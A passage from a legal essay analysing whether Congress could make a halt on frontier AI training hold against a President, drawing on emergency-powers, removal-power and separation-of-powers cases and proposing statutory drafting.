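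Their best precedent is probably Chief Justice Salmon Chase's opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), a case about the military trial of a civilian during the Civil War. Chase wrote for four justices that Congress may pass any law needed to fight a war well, except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Stevens quoted a related passage from Chase in *Hamdan*. Chase's exception would support a President who refused to obey a statute about where to use an AI system in battle. It would cover training only if the President could show that building the model was itself part of a campaign.

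Historical practice gives the President almost no support. Kennedy could draw on two centuries of recognition decisions, whereas frontier training is only a few years old. The government would have to describe the practice more broadly, for instance as Presidents choosing how to fight, but Presidents obeyed the 1992 limits on nuclear testing and the 1993 ban on research into small warheads. A court might still be persuaded if it found the practical case for presidential control strong enough. *Historical Gloss, the Recognition Power, and Judicial Review* (2015) suggests that in *Zivotofsky* the other arguments shaped how the justices read the history more than the reverse.

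A President would therefore rely most on the argument from practical need. A President can read secret intelligence about a rival's models, consult commanders and decide within hours, and Congress cannot. These are real advantages in an emergency, but if secrecy and speed were enough to give the President exclusive control, that control would extend to the development of every important weapon. Recognition needs one decision-maker because contradictory answers would leave foreign governments unsure whether the United States recognized them. A halt creates no such confusion, because it gives every laboratory the same instruction and the country follows a single policy as long as the President obeys it. Speed also matters less for a training run that takes months than for a reply to an attack.

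Congress's own powers must then be subtracted from whatever power the President has left. For a private laboratory, the power to regulate commerce covers the whole subject and leaves the President nothing. For the armed forces, Congress can rely on its powers to support them, make rules for them and withhold money. The President lost in *Hamdan* even though the case concerned a captured enemy, held by the military in a war that Congress had authorized, which is much closer to the battlefield than a company's data centre. Neither *Hamdan* nor *Zivotofsky* settles the President's strongest case, the retraining of a system already in combat.

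The Court has also deferred to Presidents about threats to national security, as in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), but in that case a statute had given the President the power to decide.

Congress could weaken its position by adding instructions about diplomacy to a halt. A bill might order the President to negotiate a worldwide pause, or to declare that a foreign government was violating one. OLC would probably object that such a clause intrudes on the President's control of diplomacy, and *Zivotofsky* would give that objection some support. The objection would not apply to the training ban itself, so Congress should put the ban and the diplomatic instructions in separate sections and provide that the ban survives if a court strikes down the instructions.

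## Dames and Moore, Learning Resources and the use of emergency statutes

A President who could point to another Act of Congress that allowed training would not need a constitutional power to override the halt. The dispute would move from category three towards category one, and a court would have to decide what the two statutes mean when read together. Bush's lawyers tried this argument with the 2001 authorization of force. Emergency statutes are better suited to it, because Congress writes them in broad terms for crises it cannot foresee.

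The Supreme Court has twice decided whether a President could go beyond the text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It allowed this in 1981 but not in 2026.

### The hostage settlement

IEEPA applies once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The President may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest.

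After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, President Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze the Iranian government's assets in the United States. As Gillman and colleagues recount, the Treasury declared that court claims on those assets would be void unless the government had authorized them. It then let creditors obtain attachments, which are court orders holding a defendant's property to pay a future judgment, but kept the right to cancel them. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that had studied sites for a nuclear power plant in Iran, said it was owed almost $3.5 million, sued, and attached Iranian property.

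Iran released the hostages on January 20, 1981. In return, the United States had agreed to end its citizens' lawsuits against Iran, send their claims to a new international tribunal and return the frozen assets by July 19. Carter and then President Reagan issued orders to carry out the agreement, and Dames & Moore challenged them. The Supreme Court heard the case on June 24 and decided it eight days later.

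In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed three presidential actions: cancelling the attachments, sending the assets to Iran and suspending the claims. Justice Rehnquist found authority for the first two in IEEPA, which lets a President "nullify" and "compel" transfers of foreign property, so they belonged in category one. Suspending the claims was harder to justify, because a lawsuit for an unpaid bill is not a transaction in Iranian property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which lets a President use means short of war to free citizens whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. Rehnquist concluded that neither Act specifically authorized the suspension.

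Rehnquist still upheld the suspension of claims, inferring consent from related statutes and from Congress's long acquiescence. Presidents had been settling citizens' claims against foreign governments since 1799, and had made at least ten such agreements since 1952 without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Congress knew of the practice and in 1949 had set up a procedure for distributing the proceeds. The U.S. Supreme Court also treated IEEPA and the Hostage Act as signs that Congress accepted a broad presidential role in international crises, although neither covered the suspension. The suspension could therefore fall close to the authorized end of the spectrum Rehnquist had described, even though no statute authorized it.

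A President's lawyers could try the same method with AI. They could point to the defence laws that fund military AI or urge the armed forces to adopt it, and to the years in which Congress let training proceed, and argue that Congress accepts frontier training as part of national defence. That argument might persuade a court before Congress passed a halt, but it should fail afterwards, because Rehnquist limited his reasoning to cases with no sign that Congress objected. He noted that Congress had held hearings on the settlement with Iran and had not disapproved it. He also stressed that the decision was narrow, though critics at the time doubted that later Presidents would treat it that way.

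### The tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. He set a 25 percent duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. After several increases, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. It conceded that a President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it did not defend these tariffs as an exercise of war powers. The tariffs therefore had no other legal basis once the statutory argument failed, so Chief Justice Roberts did not need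 to place them in one of Jackson's categories.

The six justices in the majority agreed on how to read the text. IEEPA's long list of powers mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not find another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. When Congress lets Presidents set tariffs, it usually sets limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days. No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's almost 50 years.

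The justices who rejected the tariffs disagreed about whether the President needed unusually clear permission from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, the government must show clear congressional authorization before it uses a broadly worded statute for something of great economic and political significance. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in applying the doctrine. Gorsuch regarded it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, since a President can veto any attempt to take a delegated power back. Barrett saw it as part of reading words in context. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to show that the statute didn't authorize the tariffs.

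Kagan's reasoning may be the most useful to supporters of a halt. She pointed out that if IEEPA allowed tariffs of any size for any length of time, a President could avoid every limit in the ordinary tariff laws by identifying a foreign threat. She reasoned that Congress could not have meant a general power to "regulate" imports to override those specific limits. A President who used a general emergency law to avoid a halt would be overriding a specific limit in much the same way.

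The government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because they exist to give a President flexibility. In the part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts rejected this argument, quoting Jackson's statement in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including the one Carter declared in 1979. He added that if the government was right, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the power.

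Jackson argued that courts should not give Presidents unwritten emergency powers, and he presented emergency statutes as the safer alternative. Roberts applied the same distrust to how courts read those statutes. This extends Jackson's point but seems faithful to his worry about power slipping through Congress's fingers, which Roberts also quoted. If courts infer large powers from vague emergency laws, Congress loses much of the benefit of having written those laws.

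Roberts also refused an exception for foreign affairs, though his reason was narrower. The Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, so he would not expect Congress to give it up in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers" that affect foreign relations. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine may have less force for some of those other powers, where the President and Congress have overlapping authority. His example was Congress's power to raise and regulate armies, which overlaps with the President's command of them. A government lawyer defending a military training run would quote that passage, but it would be much less useful for a commercial run because the President does not command private companies.

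Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. He considered tariffs a familiar way to regulate imports, and found it odd that a President could use IEEPA to ban all Chinese goods but not to charge a one-dollar duty on them. He thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress deliberately gives Presidents wide discretion there. He also cited Jackson, but relied on a footnote in *Youngstown* saying that the strict limits on delegating power at home do not apply to external affairs.

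Kavanaugh's best evidence was *Hamdi* and *Dames & Moore*, which he believed the Court would have decided differently if it had required clear authorization. Roberts answered that *Dames & Moore* was "exceedingly narrow" and quoted five passages in which Rehnquist had said so. Gorsuch distinguished both cases more persuasively, on the ground that they involved powers the President shared with Congress. The government had admitted that the President had no such shared power over peacetime tariffs.

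Kavanaugh would read a broad emergency law generously, but nothing in his dissent suggests that he would ignore a later Act that plainly forbade the President's action. Citing *Hamdan*, he wrote that when Congress writes a narrow statute on foreign affairs, the Court enforces its limits. He also pointed out that only three justices had applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, and doubted that their reasoning would bind the Court in future. Congress should therefore not count on the doctrine to protect a vaguely worded halt.

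### The National Guard in Chicago

Two months before the tariff ruling, the Court strictly interpreted another of the President's special powers. On October 4, 2025, Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect federal officers and property around Chicago during protests against immigration enforcement. Members of the Texas Guard followed the next day. Trump relied on a statute that allows a call-up when the President is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. A district judge blocked the deployment.

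In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court left the judge's order in place by a six-to-three vote on December 23 (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025). The government had understood "regular forces" to mean civilian law enforcement, which protesters were obstructing, but the majority thought the term probably meant the regular military. *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* (Goldsmith, 2025) explains that a President must therefore show that he is unable to execute the laws with the regular military.

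That reading brought in a second statute, the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids the military to execute the laws unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress authorizes it. The majority reasoned that the call-up power probably applies only where the regular military could lawfully execute the laws, and wrote that the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for that in Illinois (quoted in Richardson, 2025, *Supreme Court Won’t Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois*). The government replied that a President has inherent power to protect federal property, and that protecting it does not count as executing the laws. But if that is so, needing troops to protect federal property does not make a President "unable" to execute the laws, and the call-up statute does not apply.

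A President defending a training run could face the same problem. The President's lawyers might tell one court that the halt did not cover the work because it was not "training", and tell another that an emergency law did cover it because the armed forces urgently needed this training.

The ruling was preliminary, and the Court said only what the statute "likely" means. Kavanaugh agreed with the result but warned that the ruling might lead a President to use the regular military more, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s National Guard Occupation of Chicago*. Just Security notes two routes that scholars think remain open: a claim of inherent power to send active-duty troops, and the Insurrection Act, an older law on domestic use of the military. A President who loses under one emergency statute can often try another, so a law halting AI training that ruled out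 only the most obvious emergency statute would leave the others available.

### Laws that a President might cite

The Defense Production Act is the most promising of the emergency statutes. Its power to requisition property, which Truman did not use, lapsed in 1953, but Section 101 still lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the President require companies to perform contracts that the President "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of other work. The Commerce Department runs the main system for this, in which an agency puts a priority rating on a contract and the supplier must generally accept the order and fill it first. Willful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

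The word "deems" gives the President much more discretion than the word "unable" did in the Illinois case. The Act also defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act's power to collect information to order AI developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

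Section 101 expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Act's main powers more than 50 times since 1950, and the renewal it passed in 2018 ran to September 30, 2025. A priority order issued after that date is valid only if Congress has extended the powers again and the extension is still in force. A court would have to check this first. If the powers had lapsed, a President could ask Congress to revive them, but Congress could exclude frontier training when it did so.

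IEEPA is a weaker basis, though its text offers some support. It lets a President "direct and compel" the "use" of property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and some AI laboratories have foreign investors. On a literal reading, a President could declare an emergency over a rival's AI programme and compel such a laboratory to use its computers for training. *Learning Resources* makes that reading very hard to defend. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the statute and found that, apart from the disputed tariffs, each one lets a President penalize, restrict or control foreign commerce. Ordering an American company to build something for the American armed forces does not resemble any of them.

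A general authorization of military force would probably not help the President, because the Court in *Hamdi* read into such an authorization only a power that was a traditional part of warfare, and training AI models is not.

### A priority order for a training run

Suppose that in 2027 Congress passes an Act under which no person may train a model with more than 10^26 operations until a new agency has issued safety rules. The Act does not mention the Defense Production Act, whose powers are in force. In 2028 the President finds that a rival country is close to having an advanced model with military uses. The Defense Department signs a contract with a willing laboratory for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, gives the contract the highest priority rating, and tells the laboratory to start.

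A court could reject the order without deciding which statute prevails. Section 101 governs which customer a company must serve first, and it does not obviously legalize what another federal law forbids. During the pandemic the government put priority ratings on contracts for Covid vaccines, but the manufacturers still needed the Food and Drug Administration's authorization before anyone could use the vaccines. On this reading, the laboratory would have to put the Pentagon's run ahead of its other work only once the halt allowed such a run.

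The President's lawyers would prefer an example from April 2020, when Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to keep meat plants open while state and local officials were closing some over Covid outbreaks. This shows that a President can see the Act as a way to keep an industry running despite an order to stop. But federal law overrides state and local orders, whereas the halt would be a federal statute with the same rank as the Act.

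If the court found that the two Acts conflicted, it would turn to the rule that a specific law limits a general one. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an older, specific law giving Native Americans a hiring preference in one federal agency survived a later, general ban on racial discrimination in federal jobs. The halt deals with one activity and sets an exact threshold, while section 101 covers industries as different as steel and shipping, so a court would probably treat the halt as an exception to section 101.

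But that rule may not settle the conflict, because each Act is specific in one respect and general in another. The President could argue that section 101 is the specific law because it concerns only contracts needed for defence, while the halt is general because it covers every developer. The court would then have to ask what Congress was trying to do. If a priority rating from the Pentagon exempted a contract from the halt, the halt would stop very little, since the largest laboratories would all have an incentive to seek rated contracts. Kagan's objection to the tariffs applies here almost word for word.

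The rule that a later law prevails also favours the halt at first glance, because Congress passed section 101 in 1950 and the halt in 2027. The President would reply, correctly, that courts are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed another, but the halt would not repeal section 101. The government could still use that section to prioritise chips, electricity or training runs below the threshold, and would lose only the power to require the runs Congress had banned.

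The Defense Production Act expires regularly, so Congress might renew it in 2029, and the President could then argue that section 101 is the later law and overrides the halt. A new authorization of force, or funding for a military AI project, would allow a similar argument, as the Kosovo funding did. A court should be sceptical that Congress made a decision about AI by extending an expiry date. But the argument might satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, and the laboratory could be training long before a judge considered it.

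If the court sided with Congress on these points, the President would be back in category three with no statute to rely on. For a private laboratory, the reasoning of all six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority would probably lead to that result. The outcome for a training run inside the Defense Department is less certain because, given his remark about overlapping powers, Gorsuch and perhaps other justices might read section 101 more generously.

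The laboratory might escape punishment even if the President lost. Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, no person is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act resulting from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. Unlike section 101, section 707 does not expire. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the army, the Supreme Court described the provision as giving immunity. A laboratory could therefore accept the contract, finish the run and cite section 707 if the government or a later administration tried to collect fines under the halt statute. A court could still order the laboratory to stop, but only if somebody brought a case in time.

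### Wording that would close the gap

The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act would not prevent any of this, because it restrains only officials who want to stop a company's work. Congress would need a clause that applied in the other direction:

> Notwithstanding the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, any authorization for the use of military force, or any other law, no officer of the United States, including the President, may order, authorize or pay for training that this Act prohibits. A later law creates an exception only if it refers to this section by number. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act and section 203(a)(3) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act do not protect anyone who carries out such training.

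The first sentence would settle the argument about which law is more specific. It names the likely statutes so that nobody can claim Congress forgot them, and "any other law" covers those the drafters missed. The last sentence would remove the immunity in section 707 and a similar protection in IEEPA for people who follow a President's directions in good faith. Without that sentence, a laboratory could follow an order that its own lawyers thought invalid and still be confident of avoiding penalties.

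The middle sentence's demand for an express reference would not bind a later Congress. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court said that a later Congress may change or ignore such a demand. Courts still hesitate to find an exception that Congress did not mention when an earlier statute requires an express reference. The requirement would probably defeat an argument based on a routine renewal of the Defense Production Act. It might not defeat one based on a declaration of war that directed the President to use every available resource, so Congress would have to address the halt in the declaration itself.

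Kavanaugh defended the tariffs partly by arguing that IEEPA lets a President act faster than the ordinary tariff laws do. A President could make the same argument for using an emergency statute to get around a halt that had no provision for a crisis. A narrow waiver in the halt itself would weaken that argument.

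## Trump v. Slaughter and who can hold stop authority

Some halts begin only when an officer orders them, and an officer must decide whether to grant a waiver. A President who dislikes the officer's decision can dismiss the officer and appoint someone more likely to agree, without breaking the statute or claiming a war power. The Secretary of Commerce's power under the FRONTIER Act has this weakness, because Presidents can dismiss cabinet members at will.

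Andrew Jackson used this method in 1833 to stop keeping the government's money in the Second Bank of the United States. The Bank's charter left that decision to the Secretary of the Treasury, William Duane, who refused. Jackson dismissed him in September and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order within days. The Senate rejected Taney's nomination the following June, too late to affect the deposits. A laboratory could likewise finish a training run before the Senate voted on a new Secretary.

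Since 1887 Congress has often tried to prevent this by giving a power to a commission whose members the President could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the members of one such commission from removal without cause. The ruling would almost certainly apply to an AI commission with stop authority.

### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

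In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces about 80 statutes on competition and consumer protection. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that Article II let him remove them.

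Slaughter sued and won in the district court because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a cause, and a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the same removal clause. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members did not exercise the President's power.

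The Supreme Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts started from the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to one President. The President cannot execute the laws alone, so officers who help are using the President's power. Roberts thought they could be accountable to the President only if the President could dismiss them at will. He relied on the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first departments, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let President Wilson dismiss an Oregon postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required.

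Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies. An AI board that ordered a laboratory to stop training would also carry out a mandate against a private party.

Roberts also compared removal with the pardon, the veto and the recognition of foreign states, which Congress cannot restrict. That makes removal a preclusive power. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that *Humphrey's Executor* was the only example Robert Jackson gave in *Youngstown* of his third category, in which a President's power is at its lowest ebb. A President who dismisses a commissioner in violation of a statute is still in that category, but the removal power now prevails over the statute.

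Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. The question in 1789 was whether the Senate must agree to a dismissal, and she found no vote on whether Congress could limit the reasons for one. Her historical argument seems stronger, since she could cite scholars who generally favour presidential power, including Saikrishna Prakash. She also noted that for 140 years Congress, with Presidents of both parties cooperating, had created commissions whose members were protected from removal at will, and had given them large powers because they were independent.

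Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared part of that last concern. He warned, as he had in the tariff case, that a President can veto any attempt by Congress to take back a power it has delegated. The Congress that wrote the FTC's statute could not have foreseen *Slaughter*, but a Congress creating an AI board now would know that the next President could replace every member.

### Exceptions to the ruling

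Roberts left several questions open, in a part of the opinion that Thomas did not join. Some offices have no executive power at all, and Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue from the power to investigate and inform Congress. An independent AI body could therefore probably inspect data centres and publish its findings, if Congress gave it no power to act on them. The Court also reserved judgment on the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, and on functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally performed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the majority did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head.

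Congress could write a removal protection anyway and hope that a later Court would uphold it. If the Court struck it down, it would probably leave the rest of the statute in force, as Roberts noted it has usually done. The board would then keep its stop authority, but the President would control the board. Congress could guard against this with a fallback clause providing that, if a court strikes down the protection, training above the threshold becomes unlawful until Congress passes another Act.

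### The Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, alleging that she made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the Fed. Governors serve 14-year terms, and hers runs to 2038, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026). The law lets a President remove governors "for cause". A district judge ordered the government to leave Cook in office while she sued, and the Court voted five to four against suspending that order.

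According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Roberts wrote that "cause" in the statute must imply that a governor is unfit for the job, and that a President's preference for a more agreeable replacement does not qualify. Before removal, Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. The firm says Roberts also held that Congress could constitutionally give governors this protection. Congress had chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816, and they influenced monetary policy without being under the President's full control. He thought the Federal Reserve continued their tradition, although it is more powerful than they were.

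Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter* joined Roberts. Kavanaugh stressed that the government had not disputed the Federal Reserve's historical independence, and warned that even temporary doubt about it could cause turmoil in the world economy. Thomas would have held the protection unconstitutional. Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett objected mainly that the Court had decided too much at an early stage of the case.

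An AI safety board could make a similar argument about consequences. If markets need to trust that a President will not cut interest rates to win an election, the public may also need to trust that a President will not approve a dangerous model to please a donor or beat a rival country. The board's experts would need long terms to resist presidential pressure. The board's lawyers would repeat Sotomayor's criticism that the majority had not explained why central banking alone deserved an exception.

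The argument would probably fail, because the majority relied on history as well as consequences. The First Congress created no independent body to license dangerous technology. The closest modern model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor, and Sotomayor listed it among the agencies that *Slaughter* would probably bring under presidential control. If expertise and danger were enough, that commission would have a stronger claim to independence than a new AI board. Congress could try giving stop authority to the Federal Reserve, but a court would probably say that its special history covers only money. Its governors also know little about training AI models.

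Congress can still shape how a commission works. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission can act. If training is legal until the commission forbids it, a President can prevent a halt by dismissing enough members to deny it a quorum. Under a pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose, the same dismissals would keep training halted. Requiring five of seven members to approve a licence under such a pause would favour caution, though it could also block a safe and useful model for months.

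### Whether a President can make the officer's decision

Dismissing an officer is different from directing one. Duane's refusal delayed Jackson only briefly, but Jackson still had to find a Secretary who would sign the order. A President who could legally make the Secretary's decision himself would not need a willing Secretary. An officer's freedom to refuse depends partly on how Congress words the duty.

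*Kendall v. United States ex rel. Stokes* (1838) shows that a plain statutory duty can bind an executive official. A firm of mail contractors claimed that the Post Office owed it money. In an 1836 Act, Congress directed the Solicitor of the Treasury to decide how much, and the Postmaster General to credit the firm with that sum. The Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, thought the award too high and withheld about $39,000. The contractors obtained a writ of mandamus, a court order telling an official to perform a legal duty.

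Justice Smith Thompson upheld the order. Congress had left Kendall nothing to decide, since the Solicitor had fixed the amount and Kendall only had to enter it in the books. Thompson accepted that courts cannot control the President's political decisions, but denied that every executive officer is under the President's exclusive direction. When Congress lawfully imposes a duty on an officer, the law controls how the officer performs it. He called it "entirely inadmissible" to turn the President's duty to see the laws executed into a power to forbid their execution. Three justices dissented, but only on whether the court in Washington had the power to issue the writ.

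*Slaughter* did not overrule *Kendall*, which Roberts cited only in a footnote about judges in the District of Columbia. Congress could therefore provide that the Secretary of Commerce "shall" order a training run to stop within 24 hours after an approved meter records 10^26 operations. The Secretary would have almost nothing to decide, and a court could enforce the duty if someone had standing to sue. The duty belongs to the office, so it would survive the Secretary's dismissal, and under federal court rules the successor would automatically become the defendant in the lawsuit. The statute should also name an official to act if the post is vacant.

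A finding that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" requires judgment, so *Kendall* helps much less there. A court can order an officer to make an overdue decision but ordinarily cannot tell the officer what to decide. Lawyers have argued for two centuries over whether the President can tell the officer what to decide. Thomas Jefferson wrote in an 1808 letter, which Sotomayor quotes, that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled government accounts. Attorney General William Wirt advised in 1823 that a President must see that officers do their duty but may not do it for them. Attorney General Caleb Cushing took nearly the opposite view in 1855, writing that department heads could not lawfully act against the President's will.

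Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote in *Myers* that Congress might commit a decision so specifically to one officer that it was doubtful whether the President could overrule it. But the President could still dismiss the officer afterwards for deciding badly. Kagan, then a law professor, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that courts should usually read a grant of power to an executive officer as letting the President direct its use, unless Congress indicates otherwise. Other scholars think that naming the officer already indicates otherwise, since Congress names the President when it wants the President to decide.

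*Slaughter* strengthens the case that the President may direct these officers' decisions, although the Court did not rule on that question. Roberts wrote that they exercise "the President's power, not their own", and it is hard to see why a President could not say how to use it. Still, the better view seems to be that the named officer must sign. Otherwise Congress's choice of officer would mean little, and a President could use *Franklin* to avoid ordinary judicial review by making the findings personally. Congress should require the officer's own signature and written reasons for refusing a stop order or ending one. This would force someone to take responsibility, as James Comey's refusal did in 2004, though it would not stop a determined President.

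### A panel inside an agency

Congress could create a panel of AI scientists in the Commerce Department whom the Secretary would appoint and could dismiss only for cause. They would be inferior officers, and *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect such officers from removal. The Court allowed such protection for a junior naval officer in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) and for a prosecutor investigating senior officials in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Those cases may not last. The ABA Journal reports that Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, thinks *Slaughter* could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees.

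Even if the panel's protection from removal survived, the Secretary would have to be able to reverse its stop orders. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), which concerned patent judges, the Court held that inferior officers could not issue final rulings that no superior in the executive branch could review. The President could then dismiss a Secretary who declined to reverse a stop order.

A panel of scientists would bring expertise and could act within hours if its orders took effect immediately. Congress could require the Secretary to publish reasons for reversing an order, so that a court and the public could compare them with the scientists' findings. The panel would make it harder to ignore a danger quietly, but the President could still prevail.

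Congress could not avoid the problem by giving final authority to private auditors, such as the outside verifiers in Obernolte's bill. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for others. Private experts may measure and advise, but a public official must control the regulatory decision.

### An officer of Congress

The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The President cannot remove the Comptroller General, but Congress can, either by impeachment or by joint resolution for causes listed in statute. GAO already employs technical experts, so it may look like a natural place for stop authority.

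*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) rules out giving stop authority to an officer Congress can remove. A 1985 law set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the Comptroller General calculated the necessary spending cuts and the President had to order them without change. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement 7–2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that deciding what the law required the President to cut was executing the law, and that Congress may not give that work to an officer it can remove. Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, but Burger thought the power to do so made the officer subservient to Congress.

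The same reasoning would defeat a law that made training stop whenever the Comptroller General found a model dangerous. *Buckley* seems to allow an officer of Congress to inspect laboratories, report a breach or recommend an emergency bill. That would give Congress its own expertise, but someone else would have to act on the report. After *Bowsher*, Congress voted on the 1986 cuts itself and later gave the job of calculating cuts to the President's budget director.

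### A vote of Congress

Congress might prefer to keep the stop authority and use it by a vote of one house, or of both houses without the President's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents this. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives reversed the decision with a statutory veto. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. Congress had by then written nearly 300 such vetoes into law, and the Court said this was a reason to scrutinize them more closely.

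INS v. Chadha largely disabled the concurrent-resolution provision in the War Powers Resolution. Congress can avoid having to pass a second measure for the halt, which the President could veto, by prohibiting training until a later Act lifts the ban. Training then remains unlawful if the two houses disagree or do nothing.

Such a rule would satisfy *Chadha* because Congress would have enacted the prohibition in the ordinary way. But it would reduce flexibility, because Congress would have to approve each exception, and its members know less about AI than a specialist agency and may take months to agree. Special procedures could guarantee a vote within about 30 days, but either house can change its own rules. The arrangement also works only if Congress can pass the original halt.

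### A court order on application

Federal judges have life tenure, and a President cannot dismiss them. Congress could let a court stop a training run after hearing evidence of danger, much as the Taft-Hartley Act lets a court suspend a strike. During a national steel strike in 1959, President Eisenhower's Attorney General asked for an injunction under that Act on October 20, and a district judge granted it the next day. The Supreme Court upheld the order on November 7, rejecting the union's argument that the Act gave judges work that was not judicial.

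That example suggests that stop authority held by a court would survive if Congress gave judges a legal standard to apply and both sides a chance to be heard. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours in an emergency. But appeals can delay it, as they delayed the 1959 injunction for more than two weeks, and few judges could assess a claim that a half-trained model might escape human control. Court-appointed experts could help, but consulting them would take some time.

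The larger weakness is the choice of who can apply for the order. If only the Attorney General can, the President can prevent a case from starting. Congress cannot let one of its own officers sue for the government, because *Buckley* held that suing to enforce federal law is an executive function. Private plaintiffs and states would need standing to apply. A court would be more useful once it had issued an order, since the Attorney General could ask the court to end it but could not end it alone.

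A specialist AI court modelled on the Tax Court, with judges serving fixed terms, would combine expertise with some independence. *Slaughter* left the status of such courts undecided, but Chief Justice Roberts treated an agency's power to decide cases as executive, so Congress would take a considerable risk by relying on an AI court.

### A prohibition that needs no officer

If a statute directly prohibits training above a threshold such as 10^26 operations, the President cannot prevent the halt by dismissing an official. *Slaughter*, *Bowsher* and *Chadha* raise no difficulty, because Congress has made the rule itself and gives no one else the power to begin the halt. Officials would still enforce the ban, but training would remain illegal even if they failed to act.

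This is also the fastest form of halt, since it applies before a training run begins, but it draws on the least expertise. A fixed computing threshold would cover a large model that predicts the weather and miss a smaller one that helps design weapons. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so the threshold would become less useful each year.

Congress could draw on expertise by letting an agency lower the threshold but never raise it. A President who controlled the agency could then refuse to tighten the halt but could not loosen it. Under the same one-way rule, an expert panel could add dangerous types of smaller model to the prohibition. Removing the basic limit would still require an Act of Congress.

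## Winter v. NRDC and the enforcement of a halt

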